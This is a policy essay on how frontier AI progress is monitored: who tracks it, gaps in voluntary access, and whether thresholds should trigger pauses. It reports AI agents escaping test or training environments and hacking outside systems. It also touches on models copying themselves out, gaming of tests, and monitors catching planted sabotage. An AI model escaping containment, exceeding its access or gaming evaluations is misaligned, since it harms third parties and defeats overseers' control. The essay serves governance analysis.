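Private groups do most of the frequent measurement. METR relies mainly on donations and doesn't accept payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, although companies have given it free access and computing credits. Epoch AI gets most of its money from philanthropic foundations but also takes some commissions, including one from OpenAI for the FrontierMath benchmark. The AI Index, Stanford University's yearly collection of AI statistics, has had technology companies among its sponsors. These arrangements don't show that any result is wrong, but they do mean that a few donors could weaken public monitoring considerably by changing their priorities.

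| Monitor | What it watches | Access to unreleased models | Money and staff | Who could influence it | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Capabilities and risks of frontier models | Yes, if companies agree | About $80 million a year | British government | Trends and research |
| CAISSI | National security risks | Yes, if companies agree | $10 million a year; no permanent head | White House | Little on American models since June |
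| Super Intelligence Force | Policy and companies' incidents | No testing of its own | Senior officials with other jobs | White House | No findings yet |
| Auditors under the accord | Companies' safety controls | Yes | Not specified | The company | Reports to the board only |
| Pentagon committee | Path to AGI and its military effects | No special right | No staff or budget of its own | Pentagon | One report, due in January 2027 |
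| International AI Safety Report | Research on AI's capabilities and risks | No | Outside experts | Few obvious pressures | Yearly, with updates |
| UN scientific panel | Non-military AI research | No | 40 experts | UN members, who appoint it | Yearly |
| OECD indicators | AI compared with human abilities | No | OECD staff and outside experts | Member governments | Occasional ratings |
| METR | Time horizons and risks inside companies | Sometimes, by invitation | Donations; short of evaluators | Donors, and companies that grant access | Often, sometimes with redactions |
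| Epoch AI | Benchmarks, chips and spending | Rarely | Mostly foundation grants | Donors and some clients | Often within days |
| Stanford AI Index | Published statistics | No | University and sponsors | Sponsors | Yearly |

The monitors that publish most freely tend to have the least access. AISI and METR are the main exceptions, and both would be much less useful if companies stopped cooperating.

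### The case that this is enough

One could reasonably conclude from this that the present system mostly works. The trackers use different methods and have different donors, so one organisation's mistake needn't mislead everyone. They are also fast. Epoch AI had a score for Claude Fable 5.2 within days of its launch, whereas a law requiring a particular test might still require it years after every model had passed.

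Voluntary cooperation has also produced some remarkable evidence, such as METR's findings about the pace of progress at Anthropic. A regulator could have demanded similar data, but the company might have responded through its lawyers and disclosed as little as possible. Researchers who trust each other can talk frankly about what a confusing graph means.

Companies have also disclosed embarrassing incidents. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents that occurred during testing. Supporters of the accord can add that its signatories now have a shared standard and have agreed to meet regularly to improve it. A signatory that breaks a promise it made publicly beside the president risks its reputation and probably invites the regulation it wants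 to avoid.

The arrangement is also cheap. AISI and CAISSI together cost about $90 million a year, less than a tenth of 1% of the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning by July. Private donors pay for much of the other monitoring. If compulsory monitoring would mostly duplicate this work, governments should spend the money on something else.

### Where cooperation runs out

The case that present monitors are enough is strongest for released models. Epoch AI, AISI or a university can retest a released model that METR misjudges. To test unreleased models, nearly all monitors need permission from the same few companies, so having many monitors gives less protection than it appears to.

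A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that a company's research suddenly speeds up and each monitor with access has a 50% chance of noticing, independently of the others. In one version, the company always gives access. In the other, it refuses all monitors 30% of the time, perhaps because the speed-up is a commercial secret, but a monitor with legal powers gets access anyway.

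| Monitors | Chance that somebody notices if the company always cooperates | Chance if it cooperates 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Five voluntary | 97% | 68% |
| Six voluntary | 98% | 69% |
| Five voluntary and one with legal powers | 98% | 84% |

If the company cooperates fully, legal powers make no difference. If it sometimes refuses, a sixth voluntary monitor raises the chance by one percentage point, while a monitor with legal powers raises it by 16. So the dispute about voluntary monitoring is mainly about how often companies will refuse when it matters. Companies have been fairly open so far, but a company has the most to lose from openness when it is furthest ahead of its rivals, which is also when outsiders most need the information.

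The American system for testing models before release has the same weakness. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets companies give the government early access to new models. Participation is voluntary, and access begins at most 30 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). A company may already have used the model internally for much longer. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during testing, so a check timed to a model's release can come too late for that kind of incident.

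The accord's outside auditors could start earlier, but it matters who chooses them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. Assessors who want to be hired again have a reason to be lenient. The federation wants a separate clearinghouse to accredit evaluators and provide funding, which would weaken that incentive. METR avoids part of the problem without a clearinghouse by refusing payment, though it still needs the company's invitation.

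Finding a problem internally may not be enough either. On the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company months before its models began hacking outside systems. If that account is right, the second layer of the accord would have changed little, because people inside the company had already given warnings. The board committee might have done better if the warnings had reached it and its members had been willing to overrule the executives.

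Coverage is also incomplete. The accord's six signatories don't include Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese company. Outsiders can test Chinese models after release, but they know much less about the research behind them. A monitoring system that relies on cooperation with American companies could miss a breakthrough elsewhere, and an American company that fears such a breakthrough has a reason to move faster and disclose less.

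It isn't clear who in Washington would combine the evidence. CAISSI tests models, the National Security Agency decides which ones need early access, Clayton's task force collects incident reports, and the Pentagon committee studies AGI. A Democratic and a Republican senator have asked Clayton and Kratsios for a more comprehensive approach, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. The task force could combine the evidence, but it would need someone to add figures on automated research to its incident reports.

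Car safety monitoring is more mature than AI monitoring. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. No AI test is as settled as a crash test, so copying the whole system now would be a mistake. But even without a settled test, a government can require companies to hand over a model or their research data, and it can publish its findings with the dangerous details removed.

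The present monitors can follow the general progress of released models and would probably notice a large jump within weeks of a launch, but they can't reliably detect a jump inside a company that wants to hide it. Filling that gap requires at least one well-funded, independent public body that can demand access, in addition to METR and Epoch AI. AISI has the money and expertise but can't demand access, and CAISI currently lacks both the budget and the independence.

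### The proposals from the UN and Britain

Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. The existing UN panel reviews research, so an overseer with access to companies would be new. Guterres's call leaves open who the overseer would be and whether it could inspect anything. If it could only read what companies publish, it would add little to the International AI Safety Report.

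A week later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Britain would pursue the compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. The Prime Minister's Office set out the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

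For monitoring, Burnham's plan is more specific than Guterres's and could start with fewer countries. A common format for incident reports would let governments notice when the same failure occurs at several companies. If the United States and China both joined, independent checks could cover almost all the leading developers. Getting them to join will be hard, because G20 agreements normally require consensus and part of CAISSI's job is to oppose foreign regulation of American technology.

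Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, which could matter sooner than the compact. It would give AISI a direct way to report its findings to people who can act on them, which CAISSI lacked in June. But Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill. AISI would then still need companies' permission to access frontier models during the negotiations, possibly throughout 2027. Britain could instead pass a short law now giving AISI that access, and offer it to other countries as a template for the compact.

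Burnham warned that AI may be close to improving itself without human direction, but disclosing risks and incidents wouldn't necessarily show how close it is. The compact could also ask frontier companies to report Anthropic's proposed measures of automated research every quarter. OpenAI supports compulsory public tracking, so it and Anthropic, both leading companies, would find it awkward to object.

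## Whether indicators should trigger decisions

Even if every frontier company reported its figures each quarter, someone would still have to decide how to respond. A government or company can commit to a response before it sees the results, or it can review the indicators regularly and decide each time. Deciding after each review leaves more room for good judgement, but it also gives investors, competitors and voters more opportunity to apply pressure.

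### How a trigger works

A trigger has four parts: an observation, a threshold, a response, and somebody who decides whether the observation has crossed the threshold. For example, a government could commission independent estimates of how fast the leading company is improving its models. If the pace doubled, the company would have to pause larger training runs for three months, and the head of the government's testing institute would decide whether it had doubled. If the rule doesn't say who decides, the company will probably judge itself.

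Raising a threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed warnings. Suppose, for illustration, that the company's true speed-up has an 80% chance of being 1.5 times, which is manageable, and a 20% chance of being 2.5 times, which is dangerous. Suppose also that estimates of the speed-up have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5, that a needless pause costs $1 billion, and that a missed warning costs $10 billion.

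| Pause if the estimate is above | Chance of a false alarm if the truth is 1.5 | Chance of a missed warning if the truth is 2.5 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 2% | $0.45 billion |
| 1.75 | 31% | 7% | $0.38 billion |
| 2 | 16% | 16% | $0.44 billion |
| 2.25 | 7% | 31% | $0.67 billion |
| 2.5 | 2% | 50% | $1.02 billion |

The best threshold in the table is 1.75, well below the dangerous level, because missing a warning is much worse than pausing needlessly. Real estimates can be at least this noisy. METR's range for Anthropic, for example, is 1.3 to 3.

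The best threshold also depends on the response it triggers. If crossing it led only to a $100 million outside review that always reached the right conclusion, the best threshold would fall to about 1.2. The government would then hold a needless review in 73% of cases where the speed-up was manageable, but it would miss less than 1% of dangerous speed-ups. So a trigger for a review should be much more sensitive than a trigger for stopping work.

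### RAND's position on triggers

Sarma and colleagues make a similar distinction. They recommend "clear reassessment triggers" tied to observable events, such as AI becoming able to autonomously complete software projects that take several weeks, or substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. After either event, planners who had assumed that AGI was distant would need to revise their assumptions.

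But they warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically trigger a response. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. They urge caution because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance when AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They think indicators are useful for organising regular assessment and giving people a shared vocabulary.

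There are good reasons not to let indicators trigger decisions, but governments' past inaction is weaker evidence against triggers than it seems. Hardly any government had promised to act if AI passed a bar exam, so their inaction when it did shows only that milestones have little effect without decisions attached to them. That could equally be an argument for attaching decisions to milestones.

RAND's examples show how hard it is to specify a threshold, even for a reassessment. At Anthropic, AI accounted for over 80% of approved code in May but only 26% of research and development work in August. The first figure would already have triggered a reassessment, but the second would not. The software trigger involves a project of several weeks, which is far longer than METR's current tasks can reliably measure.

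Neither problem matters much if an indicator only triggers a reassessment meeting. An official who isn't sure whether AI has automated half of AI research can hold the meeting anyway. Stopping a company's training runs on evidence this ambiguous would be much harder.

### The thresholds companies set themselves

AI companies have gone further than most governments in writing down thresholds. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. GovAI also says these frameworks provided a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's framework includes the "Critical" cybersecurity level that GPT-6 Astra reached.

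Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds. For each, it separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do.

| AI can | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its current filters, access controls and security at least as strong | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams won't become much more dangerous |
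| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same case for well-funded groups |
| Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, and how it monitors them | Make a strong case that AI won't do this |
| Fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams | Log and analyse all critical AI development, and attempt ambitious security research | Make a strong case that state-backed hackers, insiders and the models themselves can't cause a catastrophe |

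Anthropic asks for arguments in the last column because it doesn't think it can yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. This avoids committing to the wrong test, but companies may disagree about whether a given argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges this, and thinks outside bodies should eventually judge the arguments.

For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a decision to go ahead if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the extra risk small. The arrangement is a little awkward because the chief executive helps decide whether the company has reached the highest threshold, where Anthropic recommends controls strong enough to stop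 even a chief executive from misusing the models.

Anthropic's earlier policy was closer to a true trigger, because it committed the company to reducing the risks from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, reasoning that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It said this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. GovAI thinks, on balance, that admitting such competitive constraints is better than leaving in place a commitment the company wouldn't follow in practice.

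Anthropic has also changed the policy often, issuing five versions between 24 February and 8 July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons among the changes since the previous report. Frequent revision is sensible when a company is learning quickly, but outsiders can't rely much on a threshold that the company can move as it gets close.

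### When Anthropic crossed its research threshold

It can be hard to tell when a company has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's threshold for automated research, for example, can be met in two ways. Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or the company could "observe or expect" AI progress at double the rate it would have had without significant help from AI. That rate must also be double the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

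A threshold of double the normal rate of progress is met when two years' progress happens in one. If better algorithms and more computing power normally make training nine times as effective each year, the threshold is an 81-fold increase in one year (9 × 9), not an 18-fold increase.

METR's review of the August risk report had already put Anthropic close to a doubling. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, follows what happened next through the documents for Anthropic's stock market listing:

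- On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past. The amended filing also said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 9 November, the technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 said that the model hadn't met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain.
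- On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

The last two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. Acting on expectations also makes sense, because the research behind an acceleration is over by the time it shows up in test scores, and a company that waited for proof would always respond late.

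The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check the decision. METR couldn't publish Anthropic's forecasts for future models, and the filing doesn't say which models the company had in mind or when it expected them. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The public therefore learned from a document written for investors that a leading company had crossed its most important safety threshold.

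Crossing the threshold had no obvious immediate effect. Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications". On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The policy doesn't list such a pause among Anthropic's planned responses to this threshold, so the pause looks more like a judgement call than an automatic consequence. Pausing releases also does little to reduce the danger the threshold was meant to address, because a model can speed up research inside the company without being released.

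### Altman and Brockman's proposal

On the same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that all AI developers should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes how this would work. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

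OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed as a shared metric a week earlier (Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

Altman and Brockman's main argument for shared limits is that caution puts a company at a disadvantage if its competitors don't do the same. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. They say the pause came "at a real competitive cost". If every company had to stop in the same circumstances, none would fall behind by doing so.

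The proposal leaves out most of what would make it a trigger. Constantin notes that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to companies that don't. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the educational technologist Stephen Downes (2026) more bluntly calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

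That criticism is fair about the current draft but too harsh on moving limits in general. A moving limit can still constrain a company if someone else controls when it moves. Suppose companies agree not to pass the first threshold until their monitoring systems catch at least 95 of 100 planted attempts at sabotage. A system with a true detection rate of 90% has about a 6% chance of passing by luck. If the company can run ten independent tests and report only the best one, the chance rises to 45%. An outside tester who allowed only one attempt would make the same rule much stricter.

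Other companies and commentators were more open, at least to common measures. Kaplan objects to basing a limit on perplexity, but he is eager to work on common measures and agrees that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but prefers it to computing power because companies keep learning to do more with the same chips.

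Amodei's essay, published alongside Anthropic's pause, fills some of the gaps. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the essay proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place evaluators inside companies with access similar to employees', and set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei would also let states pass stricter rules. Mowshowitz agrees with this but thinks even the safety practices Anthropic offers as an example are "woefully inadequate". The embedded evaluators could enforce the limits, but they would still have to measure the speed, which METR could do only roughly after eleven weeks inside Anthropic.

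### Commitment or judgement

The best argument for deciding in advance how to respond to an indicator is that the decision gets harder as people see what they would have to give up. A company that has just trained its best model has customers waiting and rivals close behind, so it will be tempted to find reasons why the threshold doesn't apply. Planning ahead also saves time. A government that has already debated its response and passed the necessary law can act in weeks, and at the current pace of AI progress that may determine whether it acts before or after the event it planned for.

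However, Anthropic's experience suggests that voluntary commitments are weak. The company gave up its strictest promise before competition had forced it to choose. This counts much less against legal triggers, because a company can't rewrite a law when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic also made commitments that apply when it is confident that its competitors are taking similar precautions, but it admits that it often won't have enough information to tell. If several companies are willing to hold back provided the others do too, the main obstacle is verification, and better monitoring could make those promises usable.

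The pauses in September and November show that companies can take costly action based on judgement rather than a fixed trigger. But OpenAI acted after an agent had escaped, and Anthropic acted three weeks after releasing its most capable public model. Judgement seems to work better after a problem becomes visible than before.

Fixed triggers fail in other ways. Companies can train models for the test or split up the work they report, and a threshold based on one measure may miss the next method of improving models, just as pretraining loss did not capture the improvement in reasoning models. An automatic response could also do harm if the threshold is wrong, for example by stopping a company from using its best model to fix security flaws that criminals are already exploiting.

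A reasonable compromise is to fix the trigger and a default response, but let a named official publicly override the response. Suppose AI's share of a company's research passed 50%, using a measure defined in law. The company would have to stop expanding the internal use of its models and give inspectors its safety case within two weeks. A regulator would then have a month to lift or extend the freeze, and would have to publish the reasons either way. A false alarm would delay the company's expansion by a few weeks, and a regulator who ignored a real warning would have to defend that choice.

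This would suit gradual changes, such as rising automation, better than emergencies. If a model is copying itself out of a company's systems, six weeks is far too long, and the company should cut off the model's access immediately and hold the review afterwards. It is also much easier to agree on whether a model is copying itself than on whether research has become twice as fast.
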